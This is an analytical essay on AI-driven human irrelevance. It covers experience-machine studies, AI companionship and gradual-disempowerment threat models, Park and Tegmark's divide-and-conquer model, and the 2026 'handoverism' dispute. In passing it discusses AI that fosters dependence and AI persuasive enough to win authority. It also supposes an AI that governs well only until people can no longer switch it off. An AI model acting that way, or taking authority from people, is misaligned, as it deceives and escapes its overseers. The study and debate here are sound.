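Some of the protesters were also angry about losing a choice. Among the 31 posts that described the change in terms such as "forced", about half appealed to users' rights, compared with 15% of the posts with little or no mention of losing a choice. People can object to a company removing a product they pay for even if they aren't in love with it.

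### Nozick's machine, entered and left

Philosophers have long asked whether people want more than pleasant experience. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), Robert Nozick asked readers to imagine a machine that could give them any experience they liked. They would float in a tank with electrodes attached to their brains, believing they were writing a great novel or making a friend. Nozick thought most people would refuse, because they want to do things and be a certain kind of person, not just feel as if they do, and because they want contact with a reality that nobody has designed for them.

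He added that nobody would need to stay outside to look after others, because everyone could plug in. Nobody in the tanks needs anybody else, so the thought experiment is a good test of whether people would accept social irrelevance.

Most people do refuse, but they may only be refusing to give up the life they know, whatever it consists of. To test this, Felipe De Brigard (2010), in *If You Like It, Does It Matter If It's Real?*, asked students to imagine learning that they had been in the machine all along, and to say whether they would stay or return to their real lives. Some were told nothing specific about their real lives, some that they were prisoners, and some that they were rich artists.

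In *Nozick's Experience Machine Is Dead, Long Live the Experience Machine!* (2014), Dan Weijers tried to avoid favouring life either inside or outside an experience machine by having participants choose for a stranger who had already spent half his life in one without knowing it. Frank Hindriks and Igor Douven retested the original story in *Nozick's Experience Machine* (2018).

| The choice | Share choosing the machine |
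|---|---|
| Enter it (Weijers) | 16% |
| Enter it (Hindriks and Douven) | 29% |
| Stay in it, knowing little about real life (De Brigard) | 46% |
| Stay in it, though really a rich artist in Monaco (De Brigard) | 50% |
| Stay in it, being really a prisoner (De Brigard) | 87% |
| Choose for a stranger who has lived half in and half out (Weijers) | 55% |

When told little about their real life, 54% of people would leave the machine, whereas 84% of Weijers's participants refused to enter it. If the two groups were alike, and nobody who would enter would also want to leave, about 30% of people would keep whichever life they already had. With Hindriks and Douven's figure for refusals, that share would be 17%. These are rough estimates because the groups were small and the questions differed, but a good part of the refusal does seem to be attachment to the status quo.

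But more than half of De Brigard's students would have given up a pleasant life for one they knew almost nothing about, apparently because it was real. Nozick was right that many people want more than pleasant experience, but wrong if he thought nearly everyone would give up a pleasant life to get it.

For a child who grows up confiding in an AI, artificial company is the status quo. If people tend to keep what they have, she would be inclined to keep it, just as people today are inclined to keep human company. She would also lose more than convenience by giving it up. De Brigard's students had to imagine leaving everyone they thought they knew, but her attachment, like that of Rui's owner, would already exist. Asking today's adults whether they would accept such a life therefore tends to underestimate how many people would accept it once they were living it.

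Artificial company also requires people to give up much less than Nozick's machine does. The widower can talk to a chatbot at eleven at night, knowing it is a chatbot, and still see his daughter the next day. Hindriks and Douven found that about 53% of people would take a pill that gave them pleasant experiences, which would disrupt their lives less than floating in a tank. So someone can sincerely refuse the tank and still accept many pleasant evenings with a chatbot.

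A chatbot doesn't really need the widower, but he may not realize this. Fang and colleagues cite research in which people who depended on Replika often saw it as having needs and emotions that they had to attend to. A chatbot that appeared to need him would make him feel needed. People who want to actually be needed would have a reason to stop using it, if they noticed the difference.

### Stigma, boredom and friends

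Many people find AI lovers repellent, but the Americans who rated 100 uses of AI in the survey described earlier were far more accepting of emotional support from AI in a crisis. Stigma may therefore discourage people from taking an AI partner but do little to stop them from confiding in a chatbot. Stigma also depends on other people finding out, and a conversation on a phone is easy to hide. A third of the British adults in Kirk's trial had used AI for company or emotional support in the previous year, though only 4% did so daily.

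Boredom may be a better defence against artificial company. Participants in the OpenAI and MIT trial had to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day, and they averaged 5.32 minutes. They received $100 for completing the study, according to *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025), so many probably took part for the money. Even so, if a few weeks of chatbot company were hard to resist, they would surely have talked for longer. Four weeks after the Replika trial ended, the word games had proved more habit-forming than the companion. Of the 439 Character.AI users whom Zhang and colleagues reached after a year, 108 had quit. Those who had used it mainly for companionship were no more likely than the rest to have kept using it.

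However, Replika and the models in the trials are older and more primitive than the best systems now available. A companion that was funny and remembered ten years of someone's life might take much longer to become dull. Kirk's results also suggest that boredom doesn't always end the attachment, since some participants wanted the AI more as they enjoyed it less.

In the Gallup survey, around 93% of young people had at least one strong in-person friendship, and respondents considered these friendships their strongest. In most countries, those with AI companions were more likely to rate the relationship as middling than as either good or bad. These findings are evidence against the idea that a generation is already abandoning human company. But the 93% includes anyone with a single close friend, so a girl who had four and now has one still counts. To find out whether AI is replacing some of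 young people's friends, Gallup would have to follow the same people for years and track how many friends they keep and how often they talk to them.

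## Gradual displacement: why there may be no moment to refuse

Gradual displacement is the replacement of people task by task and group by group, with no single moment of decision. A woman who confides in a chatbot decides how to spend her evening, and an agency that stops hiring translators makes a decision about its costs. Neither decides whether society should go on needing people, and perhaps nobody ever will. Convenience and seduction explain why someone might hand over a task or a friendship, while gradual displacement concerns the combined effect of millions of such choices, including on people who never made one.

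The experiments described so far may therefore miss something, because they gave people an offer they could refuse. Jacobs offered workers an income in place of their jobs, and Nozick offered his readers a place in a tank. If displacement is gradual, nobody makes such an offer. People who would vote against becoming irrelevant could become irrelevant anyway, without changing their minds or being outvoted.

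### From Butler to Bill Joy

In Samuel Butler's satirical novel *Erewhon* (1872), a traveller reaches a remote country that has banned most machinery and reads the treatise that persuaded its people to do so. The treatise predicts that machines will evolve as animals did, only much faster, and end up as the masters. It expects this to happen without a war, because people keep whichever machines serve them best and depend on them more with every improvement. It claims that people would already die out in six weeks if they lost all their machines and the knowledge of how to make them. It warns that "our bondage will steal upon us noiselessly and by imperceptible approaches", because each step is small and people get used to anything.

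The novel's plot contradicts the treatise, because the treatise itself brings about the moment of decision that its author thought would never come. The Erewhonians read the warning and fight a civil war over it, which kills half the population. The opponents of machines win and destroy everything invented in the previous 271 years.

Bill Joy, a co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, popularized a later version of the argument in his article "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us" (2000). He had read a passage about machines in a book by the inventor Ray Kurzweil and found it troubling before he learned that it was by Theodore Kaczynski, the "Unabomber", whose bombs killed three people and injured many others. Joy considered Kaczynski criminally insane but thought the passage deserved an answer.

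Kaczynski argues that people will let machines make more and more decisions because the machines' decisions will bring better results. He doesn't expect people to hand over power deliberately or machines to seize it. Eventually, he expects, the decisions needed to run society will become too complex for people to make intelligently, and people will depend on the machines so heavily that "turning them off would amount to suicide". He also considers that a small elite might keep control. It would no longer need everyone else's work, and might kill them or keep them contented, like pets. Joy answered that people should give up some lines of research altogether.

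Butler's treatise explains why people don't refuse early on, when each machine is useful and the danger looks remote. Kaczynski's passage explains why they can't refuse late, when they would die without the machines. Neither covers much of the time in between. Suppose a hospital lets AI schedule its operating theatres, then read its scans, then direct its surgeons. In the second year, a nurse who wants to stop seems unreasonable. By the twentieth, nobody on the staff can run a ward without AI, and stopping would kill patients. But in the eighth year, the staff may be able to see where things are heading and still know how to do the work, so they become fully dependent only if they let those middle years pass without stopping.

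### How institutions might stop needing people

Kulveit and colleagues offer the most developed account of why a whole society might do that. They begin by claiming that economies, states and cultures currently serve people's preferences fairly well, but that nothing guarantees they will continue to.

Their second claim is that people control institutions in two ways. One is explicit, such as voting and choosing what to buy. In *Position*, a shorter version of the paper, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) call the second kind implicit. It exists because institutions can't function without people. A government that taxes wages has a reason to keep workers healthy and educated. A ruler who wants to crush a protest needs soldiers who will obey. When the garrison in Petrograd stopped firing on crowds and joined them in February 1917, the tsar fell within days, without a vote. People easily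 overlook this kind of influence because no society has ever been without it.

Third, if AI takes over the work and the thinking, people lose their implicit influence and much of their explicit influence. A long general strike could bankrupt a government that gets 80% of its revenue from taxing wages and what people buy with them. The same strike would do little damage to the government's finances if taxes on AI companies later supplied 95% of its revenue.

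The fourth claim is that AI could be more effective than people at pursuing harmful goals that institutions already reward. A company can make money from an addictive gambling app, for example, but its human designers may have qualms, work slowly or leak the plans. The fifth is that trouble in one institution spreads to the others, since money buys political influence, which in turn brings in more money. Kulveit and colleagues conclude that if all of this continues, people will end up disempowered, probably permanently. In the extreme, they might be unable to feed themselves.

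Gradual displacement doesn't require any AI to rebel or deceive anyone. In *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, the blogger Zvi expects a similar outcome even if every AI does what its user and developer want, because people will voluntarily give AI more and more power.

Sharma and colleagues looked for conversations in which Claude distorted people's beliefs, values or actions, and they suggest how such distortion could contribute to gradual displacement. Teams of people and AI might produce work that doesn't reflect what the people in them value, and still beat people working alone because they are faster or more capable. Competition would then fill the economy with that kind of work. Few conversations in the study looked severe, but a slight distortion in every team would be enough if those teams always won.

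The closest real evidence comes from states that live on oil revenue, which Kulveit and colleagues cite as examples of governments that can neglect their citizens because they don't need to tax them. The pattern has exceptions, such as Norway, which was a stable democracy before it found oil and has remained one. That is encouraging for countries that already have strong institutions, but Norway's government still relies on Norwegians to staff its hospitals, police and army, whereas a government with capable enough AI would not rely on its citizens for this work.

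### Richer and less powerful

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative disempowerment, in which people's share of wealth and influence shrinks while their standard of living may rise, from absolute disempowerment, in which people lose the means to meet their own needs.

As an invented example, suppose people own nearly all of a world economy that produces $100 trillion a year. AI then multiplies output a hundredfold, to $10,000 trillion, while people's share falls to 2%. They now receive $200 trillion, so on average they are twice as rich, but 98% of output goes to someone or something else. If AI systems and the firms that run them then bid up the price of land and energy, people might no longer be able to afford enough food, even if their share stayed at 2%.

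People are likely to accept relative disempowerment while it lasts, because they can afford more every year. By the time they had a reason to revolt, they might have few means of doing so.

In a reply to Kulveit and colleagues on the Effective Altruism Forum, Matthew Barnett suggested that a gradual and peaceful loss of power could be good. Groups often lose relative power as economies grow, and people don't generally regret that the industrial revolution weakened the aristocracy.

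The British aristocracy also saw its power going and couldn't keep it. Falling rents had weakened landowners for decades by 1911, when the House of Lords voted 131 to 114 to give up its absolute veto over legislation. It agreed because the government had threatened to create enough new peers to outvote it. The lords had a chance to refuse, but it came too late to be much use. They remained comfortable afterwards, which supports Barnett. However, they lost power to people who also needed food, homes and safe streets, while AI systems or automated firms would not need those things for themselves.

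### Whether people would notice

Kulveit and colleagues argue that people would struggle to stop gradual displacement even if they noticed it, because they would have to use one institution to control another while all of them were changing. For example, voters might ask the state to protect human jobs. Companies that profit from replacing workers would spend some of the profit on lobbying and on shaping public opinion, and each success would give them more to spend. A state that no longer depended on taxes on wages would also have less reason to listen to voters, and AI would give it better ways to influence them.

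Most Americans already expect AI to mean fewer jobs. In October 2026, CBS News' *The AI doom scenario you've never heard of* introduced a general audience to gradual disempowerment, which one researcher in the piece calls "a civilization-scale problem". But the argument doesn't depend on people being unaware, because Kulveit and colleagues doubt that those who notice will have enough power, soon enough, to do anything about it.

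Several published replies argue that at least some people will. The podcaster Rob Wiblin put one to David Duvenaud, who wrote the paper with Kulveit. It holds that if people own every AI, everything the AIs earn goes to people, who should end up more powerful than ever. Duvenaud thought trying to set up such protections was a great idea. But most people own little or no stock in AI companies, so human ownership could leave them as powerless as before, and even shareholders rely on a state to enforce their claims.

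*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* accepts that governments may neglect citizens whose labour has no value, and that power may pass to a small number of capital owners, executives and officials, but it disputes that those people would lose power too. It argues that if AI does what they tell it to, the leaders of the United States, China and the top AI companies could change course when they saw things going wrong. Climate change is a reason for doubt. Governments have understood the danger for decades and still done too little, each afraid of paying more than its rivals. If the essay is right, human extinction is less likely, but a nurse or a translator would be just as irrelevant with a few thousand powerful people in charge as with none.

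A commenter on the LessWrong version of the paper by Kulveit and colleagues wanted more concrete scenarios and more evidence for its empirical claims. The criticism is fair, because the paper describes what each institution has an incentive to do but not how strong those incentives are or how long any stage would take. This makes it hard to say what observation would count against the paper's argument.

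*Preconditions of Gradual Disempowerment* questions whether institutions serve people's preferences even now. It cites a 2014 study in which the political scientists Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page examined 1,779 American policy issues from 1981 to 2002. They concluded that when most citizens disagree with economic elites or organised interests, the citizens generally lose. If so, people have less to lose than Kulveit and colleagues suppose. But people's usefulness would then protect them more than their votes do, and AI threatens their usefulness first.

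The same essay describes a paper by Subramanyam Sahoo (2026) that adds lost skill to the argument. People are slower than AI, so institutions delegate more work to it. People then get out of practice and become even less able to take the work back. This is similar to the translator's problem with difficult emails, but on the scale of a government. The loss of skill would shorten the middle years in which people can both see the danger and manage without AI.

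### Why threatened groups fail to unite

People who notice a threat may still fail to act together against it. *Divide-and-Conquer Dynamics in AI-Driven Disempowerment* (Park and Tegmark, 2023) presents a mathematical model of why this might happen. In the model, a pro-human movement wants to limit AI to uses that assist people, while an AI replacement movement wants no such limits.

The pro-human movement consists of *m* separate parts, such as artists, actors and lawyers who each campaign alone, and its opponents consist of *n* parts. The opponents' total strength, relative to the pro-human movement's, is *s*. Each side splits its strength equally among its parts, and the two sides fight a series of battles, one part against one part. The odds that the pro-human side wins a battle are its part's strength against the other's, which works out at *n* to *sm*. It wins the whole conflict if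 it gets *n* battles ahead, and loses if it falls *m* battles behind. Its overall chance of winning is

q = (1 − (sm/n)^m) / (1 − (sm/n)^(m+n))

except when *sm* equals *n*, in which case q = m/(m+n). With ten opposing parts (*n* = 10), the results are as follows.

| Parts in the pro-human movement | Chance of winning if opponents are twice as strong (s = 2) | If four times as strong (s = 4) |
|---|---|---|
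| 1 | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| 2 | 0.84 | 0.39 |
| 5 | 0.33 | 0.001 |

A united movement wins 71% of its battles against opponents four times as strong, because it brings its full strength against a tenth of theirs. If it splits into five parts, each part wins only a third of its battles, and the movement as a whole has almost no chance of winning.

Against the weaker opponents, though, a movement split in two does slightly better than a united one, because it can lose a battle and recover, while a united movement is finished if it loses its first. When most battles are winnable, that second chance helps more than the extra strength that comes from uniting. Park and Tegmark prove that full unity is best once the opponents are strong enough, and they think AI's backers are that strong.

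In the formula, the movement's chance also depends heavily on how divided its opponents are. If the ten opposing parts merged into one with the same total strength, a united movement's chance at *s* = 4 would fall from 0.60 to 0.20. Rivalry between AI companies may therefore be one of the pro-human movement's main advantages.

Park and Tegmark then ask when a member would agree to unite. Uniting costs each member *c* now, and victory brings each of them *b* in every later period. The more heavily a member discounts the future, the higher is *r*. A member agrees only if

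(b/c) × (q_united − q_divided) / (e^r − 1) > 1

Suppose some illustrators ask a lawyer for $1,000 towards a joint campaign. The opponents are four times as strong. If she joins, two parts become one and the chance of victory rises from 0.39 to 0.60. If she discounts the future by about 5% a year (*r* = 0.05), she should pay as long as victory is worth more than about $240 a year to her. The model contains five reasons she might refuse.

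| Weakness | Definition in the model | The lawyer |
|---|---|---|
| Myopia | High *r*: she cares little about the future | At *r* = 1, victory would have to be worth about $8,000 a year |
| Naivety | She underestimates *b* relative to *c* | She thinks AI threatens $100 of her yearly income, when it threatens most of it |
| Collaborationism | She believes *b* is negative | She expects to gain if AI replaces people, so she would refuse even if uniting were free |
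| Defeatism | She believes *s* is very large | If she thinks *s* is 20, unity gives a 0.05% chance, and victory would have to be worth about $105,000 a year |
| Complacency | She believes *s* is very small | If she thinks *s* is 0.5, the movement has a 99% chance without her money |

The lawyer's figures are invented but follow from the formula. Defeatists and complacent people behave the same way, even though they hold opposite beliefs. A campaigner who frightens the complacent by stressing how powerful AI companies are may turn some of them into defeatists. Collaborationists range from engineers who earn high salaries by automating other people's jobs to successionists, who think it would be good, or at least acceptable, for AI to replace humanity. Kulveit has examined the spread of successionist views separately.

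Park and Tegmark collected statements by AI industry leaders that could encourage each weakness. Andrew Ng, for example, compared worrying about AI to worrying about overpopulation on Mars, which would make anyone who believed him complacent. Park and Tegmark acknowledge that such statements don't prove a deliberate strategy, and many of the speakers probably meant what they said.

### The digital artists

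Park and Tegmark's main example is digital artists. In July 2022, the image generator Midjourney produced promising pictures but could not yet fully replace an artist's work. Some artists wanted to fight at once. Others heard that the technology was overhyped and waited. In December 2022, the artist DM Hemlock described being torn because respected colleagues disagreed about whether to oppose AI art or expect things to be fine. Hemlock also doubted that people could change the outcome. By July 2023, Midjourney's pictures had improved so much that, in Park and Tegmark's judgment, many artists had lost their income indefinitely.

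Hemlock's post shows two of the five weaknesses. The colleagues are complacent, and Hemlock expresses something like defeatism. The post also shows how objecting to AI because it performs badly can weaken resistance. An artist who thinks AI pictures are bad has little reason to organise against them, and by the time they are good, her clients may already have left. Another artist wrote in January 2023 that part of art's appeal had been the belief that it was almost impossible to automate.

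But Park and Tegmark rely on a few social media posts, so they can't show how many artists waited out of complacency. Some may have been too busy or may have liked the new tools. The example also doesn't show that fighting in 2022 would have worked. Artists have little control over whether a company trains a model on images already online, and most of their clients could use Midjourney whatever the artists did.

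### What the model leaves out

The model describes how disunity could defeat a movement, but nobody has measured *m*, *n* or *s*, so it doesn't show that disunity has held back resistance to AI. Park and Tegmark support the model with historical cases such as Napoleon's first Italian campaign, in which he beat a larger force by dividing it, and the plastics industry's promotion of recycling, which drew environmentalists' attention away from the amount of plastic it made. These cases illustrate the model well, but anyone looking for examples of divide and conquer will find some, and the paper doesn't count the divided movements that won.

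In the model, any member can veto a merger, so the lawyer knows it won't happen if she refuses. In a real campaign, she could keep her $1,000, let others pay and still benefit if they won. Economists call this free riding, and it would tempt even a patient, well-informed lawyer with a great deal to lose. The veto assumption makes unity look easier than it is by removing this temptation, but it also makes unity look harder because real coalitions usually go ahead without everyone.

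The model also leaves out that most people both gain and lose from AI. The lawyer may later lose work to it, but she saves money now by using it to illustrate her website. A movement to defend work in general would ask people like her to give up something they use. Such a movement could lose one occupation at a time, because people readily approve of automating jobs that aren't theirs, as Friis and Riley's survey suggests.

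Finally, *s* stays fixed throughout the conflict, but workers' main means of resistance, refusing to work, becomes less effective as AI improves. Park and Tegmark discuss this outside the formula. They expect a race between companies that want people to depend on AI and a public that is slow to mobilise, and they warn that future victims who wait may lose the income and leverage they could have used to help.

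### A society that fights back

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, argues that accounts such as Kulveit's leave out too much of how societies behave. They include plenty of feedback that worsens displacement but almost none that slows it. People in these accounts are mainly onlookers whom an AI-run state can placate or suppress. Yet people have repeatedly organised against disruptive technologies since the Luddites, though Jedlička grants that the early machine-breakers often had little lasting effect.

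He identifies several processes that could turn gradual displacement into conflict. People respond to what they believe about a technology as well as to what it does, so they may organise against AI if they blame it for layoffs, even where bad management was responsible. The workers at risk this time include many skilled professionals, who may be better placed to organise than weavers were. Psychologists have also found that people who feel they are losing a freedom often try to get it back, a response known as reactance.

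Countries will respond differently. Jedlička expects the European Union's labour protections to soften the effects of job losses, and the Chinese Communist Party to keep tight control over how AI spreads, while the United States regulates less. Kulveit and colleagues describe a global loss of power, but if AI displaces people faster in some countries than others, the slower countries can see what happens, which could give them the warning the artists didn't get. They could also decide to adopt AI faster if the countries ahead of them grew much richer or better armed.

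Jedlička calls the most dramatic possibility a "social singularity", a sudden change in society caused by people's expectations of advanced AI, perhaps before that AI exists. People who fear disempowerment could redirect or halt AI development, and so prevent what they predicted. The Erewhonians in Butler's novel did this, and Jedlička mentions Butler among the writers who imagined it.

Expectations can also prevent resistance. If enough people believe that displacement is inevitable, they won't resist, and the belief will come true, as it does in a bank run. Some people will even fight for AI. Jedlička imagines "AI-loyalists", whose jobs depend on the industry or who have bonded with an AI, opposing the people AI has displaced. The users who protested to keep GPT-4o would be likely to join them.

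His critique convincingly challenges the view that a smooth, unopposed decline is the only likely path, but it doesn't show that people would win. He describes mechanisms without estimating how strong they are or when each would prevail, and he accepts that a state could suppress a revolt and emerge stronger. He also thinks events might follow the gradual account for a long time before unrest broke out, seemingly without warning. If unrest began only after people had lost their leverage, there would be a lot of conflict, but it would come too late for refusal to work.

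### If progress is fast

Another objection is that AI is advancing too quickly for people to miss what is happening. Small changes escape notice when they are spread over so long that few people remember how things were before. If 1% of a country's jobs disappeared each year for 30 years, many workers would see it as normal, but losing 30% in one year would dominate the next election. AI looks closer to the second case. The best system's score on freelance commissions rose about sixfold in less than a year, and most Americans say AI is developing too fast.

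This is a serious problem for Butler's version of the argument, which relies on people getting used to each step. It is less serious for Kulveit's, because there "gradual" means that no single event takes power from people, and such a process could still be over in a few years.

AI can also improve much faster than it visibly displaces people. Few workers so far report losing a job to AI. But a company can leave jobs unfilled when people retire, and graduates who can't find a first job aren't counted as layoffs. So even people who know AI is getting better may see each loss as one person's bad luck.

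If AI displaced people quickly, they would have more reason to act but less time to do it. People can respond very quickly to a sudden threat. In the spring of 2020, governments shut down much of the world economy within weeks of realising how dangerous Covid-19 was. But the deaths were easy to count, and hardly anyone wanted the virus to spread. AI could arrive just as suddenly, but its politics could be more like those of climate change, because the thing that causes the harm also saves people money every day.

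Institutions can create moments of decision that wouldn't otherwise arise. American film and television writers had to renegotiate their contract in 2023, when AI was not yet good enough to replace them. They went on strike for 146 days and won significant protections against AI. "This is the last time any of these unions will have leverage," said Justine Bateman, a member of both the writers' and the actors' unions, during the strike. Because the contract had an end date, the writers had to decide together, before they had come to rely on AI themselves. Freelancers like the French translator have no such contract, so they never have to decide together.

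## Arguments for handing over, and for being replaced

Gradual displacement could take power from people without anyone asking them. Some people want society to hand over power deliberately, because they expect AI to make better decisions than humans do. A few think it would be good for AI to replace humanity altogether. Anyone convinced by these arguments would endorse a change that people might otherwise only tolerate because of convenience and competition.

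### Tasks, authority and succession

People who favour "handing over to AI" may hold any of three views:

- AI should do particular tasks, such as driving a taxi or designing a drug, for purposes that people choose.
- AI should hold authority, so that its decisions stand even when the people they affect disagree.
- AI should succeed humanity, so that the future belongs to machines whether or not any people are left.

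These views differ partly in what happens when somebody objects. A robot taxi pulls over if its passenger tells it to stop. If an AI with authority over a city's roads closes a street, residents can't reopen it by objecting, and once AI has replaced humanity, nobody is left to object.

Someone can hold one of these views and reject the others. A surgeon who is glad to let AI operate may want no AI in parliament. A person may want a wise AI to govern because it would keep people safe, and so disagree with anyone who thinks people should be replaced. A society could also automate every task, making its people economically irrelevant, without giving AI any formal authority.

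A handover is a deliberate transfer of decisions or authority from people to AI. It can be as small as letting software set a hospital's rota, but recent arguments have mostly been about authority over society as a whole. *Handing over humanity* (Teslo, 2026) describes "handoverism" as the view that humanity should survive but entrust the direction of its future to AI.

### The argument from better decisions

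Mills (2026), in *AI leaders clash over surrendering human free will*, reports the main argument for handing over. Once AI can demonstrably cure diseases or prevent disasters better than any person, its proponents think, refusing to give it control becomes irrational or even unethical. Written out in full, the argument is:

1. In some domain, AI will make better decisions than people.
2. Worse decisions in that domain cost lives.
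3. Wanting to stay in control is not a good enough reason to let people die.
4. People should therefore hand that domain over to AI.

Proponents often cite self-driving cars. About 39,000 people died on American roads in 2024. If AI drivers caused a fifth as many deaths per mile, replacing every human driver would save about 31,000 lives a year. Anyone who still drove to work for pleasure would be putting strangers at risk, when they could drive on a private track instead.

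Driving suits the argument unusually well. Nearly everyone agrees on what makes a good journey. Cars make millions of trips, so statisticians can compare AI with human drivers on the same roads. If the AI turns out worse than expected, a city can withdraw its permission, at least while enough people remember how to drive. People also still decide where the cars go and set the speed limits.

The human average, though, includes drunk and exhausted drivers, so an AI that beats it may still be worse than a sober, careful person. One faulty update could also affect a whole fleet at once, whereas human drivers mostly make separate mistakes. Ron Theusch, the truck driver who worries that self-driving trucks will work, would also lose his living. But that is a better reason to compensate him than to let people die. If AI cars were that safe, the case for handing over most driving would be strong.

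### From driving to governing

Governments start wars and mishandle famines, so bad government can kill far more people than bad driving. This makes the argument tempting for government, though its other premises are harder to defend there.

It is often unclear what a better decision would be. Suppose a government can afford either to raise pensions or to cut taxes for young families. An AI might predict the effects of both far more accurately than the finance ministry. But voters also disagree about what the young and the old owe each other, and a better forecast doesn't settle that, so the AI could take over the forecasting and leave the choice to voters. In other public decisions, as in driving, people largely agree on the goal. Everyone wants ambulances to arrive quickly, so a city could let AI dispatch them. The argument therefore supports automating a lot of the work inside government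 much more than it supports letting AI govern.

Even where there is a right answer, people need some way of knowing that the AI will find it and act on it. Scott Alexander, who wrote the story about the whispering earring, has defended a version of handover in which people ask a godlike AI to arrange the world as it sees fit. He would do this only if people had determined "to our own satisfaction" that the AI was fully aligned, meaning roughly that it had the right goals. Teslo doubts that anyone could determine this, and her doubt is hard to answer because nobody can run the same country through the same decade twice, once under AI and once under people. An AI might also govern well while people could switch it off, then change once they couldn't.

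An AI clever enough to govern would probably also be good at convincing people that it governed well. Kulveit, in *The Memetics of AI Successionism*, warns against confusing progress in persuasion with progress in moral philosophy. Some users of GPT-4o became emotionally dependent on it or campaigned for AI rights, although few people would want it to run the future.

### Why a better ruler might still have no right to rule

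Even if people could be certain that an AI would govern better, they might still object that it had no right to govern. If a foreign army occupied Italy and ran the railways and hospitals better than the Italians had, Italians could still reasonably want it to leave. People who lose an election generally accept the result because they had a vote and will get another, not because they think the winner is wiser.

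Teslo questions the legitimacy of a handover, asking where the consent of most of humanity would come in. One reply from supporters is that a majority could vote for AI rule in a referendum. But an ordinary election binds people for a few years, whereas this vote could permanently bind the losing side and everybody's grandchildren.

People may also value deciding for themselves, whether or not they decide well. A man whose aunt could choose him a better wife may still want to choose his own. According to Fondacaro's *Would I Press the AI Button?* (2026), the New York Times columnist Ezra Klein asked readers in October 2026 to imagine a button that would bring them new cures, cheap energy and freedom from drudgery. In return, AI would get so far ahead of people that they would barely understand their world, and they could never take back control. Klein leaned towards not pressing the button.

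Fondacaro objects that Klein sees the matter from the top of the intellectual hierarchy. One of Klein's examples is his father, a mathematician in a field whose central problems OpenAI's systems solved in an afternoon. Most people have never worked at the frontier of knowledge, and they already depend on others who understand things they don't. This is a good reply if people lose only pride, but it is less convincing if they also lose control. A bus driver who can't follow monetary policy can still join millions of others in voting out a government that gets it wrong.

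### What happens if the decision is a mistake

Legislatures already hand over some decisions to bodies that make them better, as when many gave central banks the power to set interest rates. But the legislature can change the bank's mandate or take the power back, and the bank has no soldiers to stop it. An AI that ran the army, the police and the courts would control everything people might use to remove it.

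When a decision is permanent, it can be worth waiting even if people die because of the delay. Suppose that government by a good AI would be worth one unit a year more than human government, government by a bad AI would be worth one unit less, and a handover could never be undone. Society can hand over now or spend 20 years on tests that would expose half of all bad AIs. If the tests show that the AI is bad, people go on governing themselves. The expected gains over 1,000 years are as follows.

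| Chance that the AI is good | Hand over now | Test for 20 years first |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 800 | 833 |
| 99% | 980 | 965 |

If the AI has a 90% chance of being good, testing it first is better, because halving the risk of a permanent mistake is worth more than 20 years of good government. If the chance is 99%, society should hand over at once. The two options are equal at about 96%. These numbers are all made up, but they illustrate the disagreement. People who say that more people die with every year of delay may be right, but whether that justifies handing over at once depends on how confident they can be in the AI and how much testing would tell them.

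Waiting could also give people time to become better judges of whether to hand over to AI. Kulveit allows that some future version of humanity may want to, but thinks people are still far from the limits of how wise they could become, individually and together. He would rather they became wiser before deciding.

### The dispute of November 2026

The argument over handover became a public quarrel between AI companies when Mills published her report in Axios on 25 November. According to people familiar with internal discussions at Anthropic, some employees had come to expect that humans will safely hand authority to superintelligent systems rather than fight to keep it, and to think that in many cases they should. The sources are anonymous, so it is hard to tell how many employees think this or how much authority they have in mind. A spokesperson told Mills that Anthropic's chief executive,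 Dario Amodei, had often publicly argued for human control, and that the company trains Claude not to undermine human oversight.

Rival executives were already criticising the idea, without naming Anthropic. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote on 22 November that "we should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI". The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026) reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI had said earlier that month that losing all agency and control in return for a cure for cancer would be "a terrible sales pitch". Mills also quotes him as saying he wants people to have "the agency over the future".

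Mills contrasted these statements with Amodei's earlier ones. In a New York Times interview in February, Amodei said that people would really want to "turn it over" to AI when lives and safety were at stake. The same month, he said that fully autonomous weapons might eventually be needed to defend democracy if its adversaries deployed them first. In 2024 he predicted that AI systems would lead research projects and give orders to humans. His essay "Machines of Loving Grace", from the same year, describes a possible economy in which AI systems distribute resources according to what they judge worth rewarding in people. But he has also said that in many cases people will want to stay in charge even if they make worse decisions than AI would.

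Amodei replied on the day the report appeared. He called it "absurd" to suggest that he wanted people to surrender their free will to AI, and said that society should never sacrifice legitimacy or self-determination for efficiency or security. *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026) reports that he compared the question to old arguments about autocracy. In his view, even if a central authority could make decisions more efficiently, speed would not justify giving up self-government. Axios told Castro that it stood by its reporting.

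Amodei's main complaint was that the Axios report blurred the difference between letting AI govern society and letting it complete a task from beginning to end. He wrote that handing over governance is "a terrible idea" (Constantin, 2026, *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’*). He has mixed views on letting AI complete tasks such as driving a car, designing a cancer drug or writing software. He said that more freedom for AI is "clearly desirable in many cases and will save a lot of lives" (Mills, 2026, *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will*). But he would accept limits on AI that builds the next generation of AI, and might slow or stop some deployments to give people time to adapt to losing jobs.

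He also accused rivals of repeating slogans such as "AI should be just a tool" without making their products any differently. Mustafa Suleyman, who leads AI at Microsoft, agreed about the slogans. These executives sell competing systems, and Anthropic had listed its shares only a week earlier, so each had a commercial reason to look like the one who would keep people in charge.

### Whether the distinction holds

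Some of Amodei's earlier remarks fit his distinction, and others fit less well. An AI that makes the decisions during an operation is completing a task. An AI that leads a laboratory has authority over the people in it, though they can resign. Autonomous weapons would also complete a task, but governments rely on armed force to stay in power. The AI that distributes resources is the hardest to fit, because who gets what is one of the main decisions governments make. He presented it as only one possibility and suggested that it might base its decisions on human values. According to The Straits Times, his reply did not address his earlier remarks.

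Commentators disagree about how to read Amodei. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who expects people to give AI more and more power voluntarily, considers the first Axios report uncharitable. In *Being Against Handoverism*, Mowshowitz (2026) points out that anyone who uses an AI to write code already lets it make some decisions, and he finds Amodei's denial consistent with Amodei's other public statements. Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, thinks it is reasonable to infer from Amodei's writing that he supports handover, and says other leaders at Anthropic have been much more explicit.

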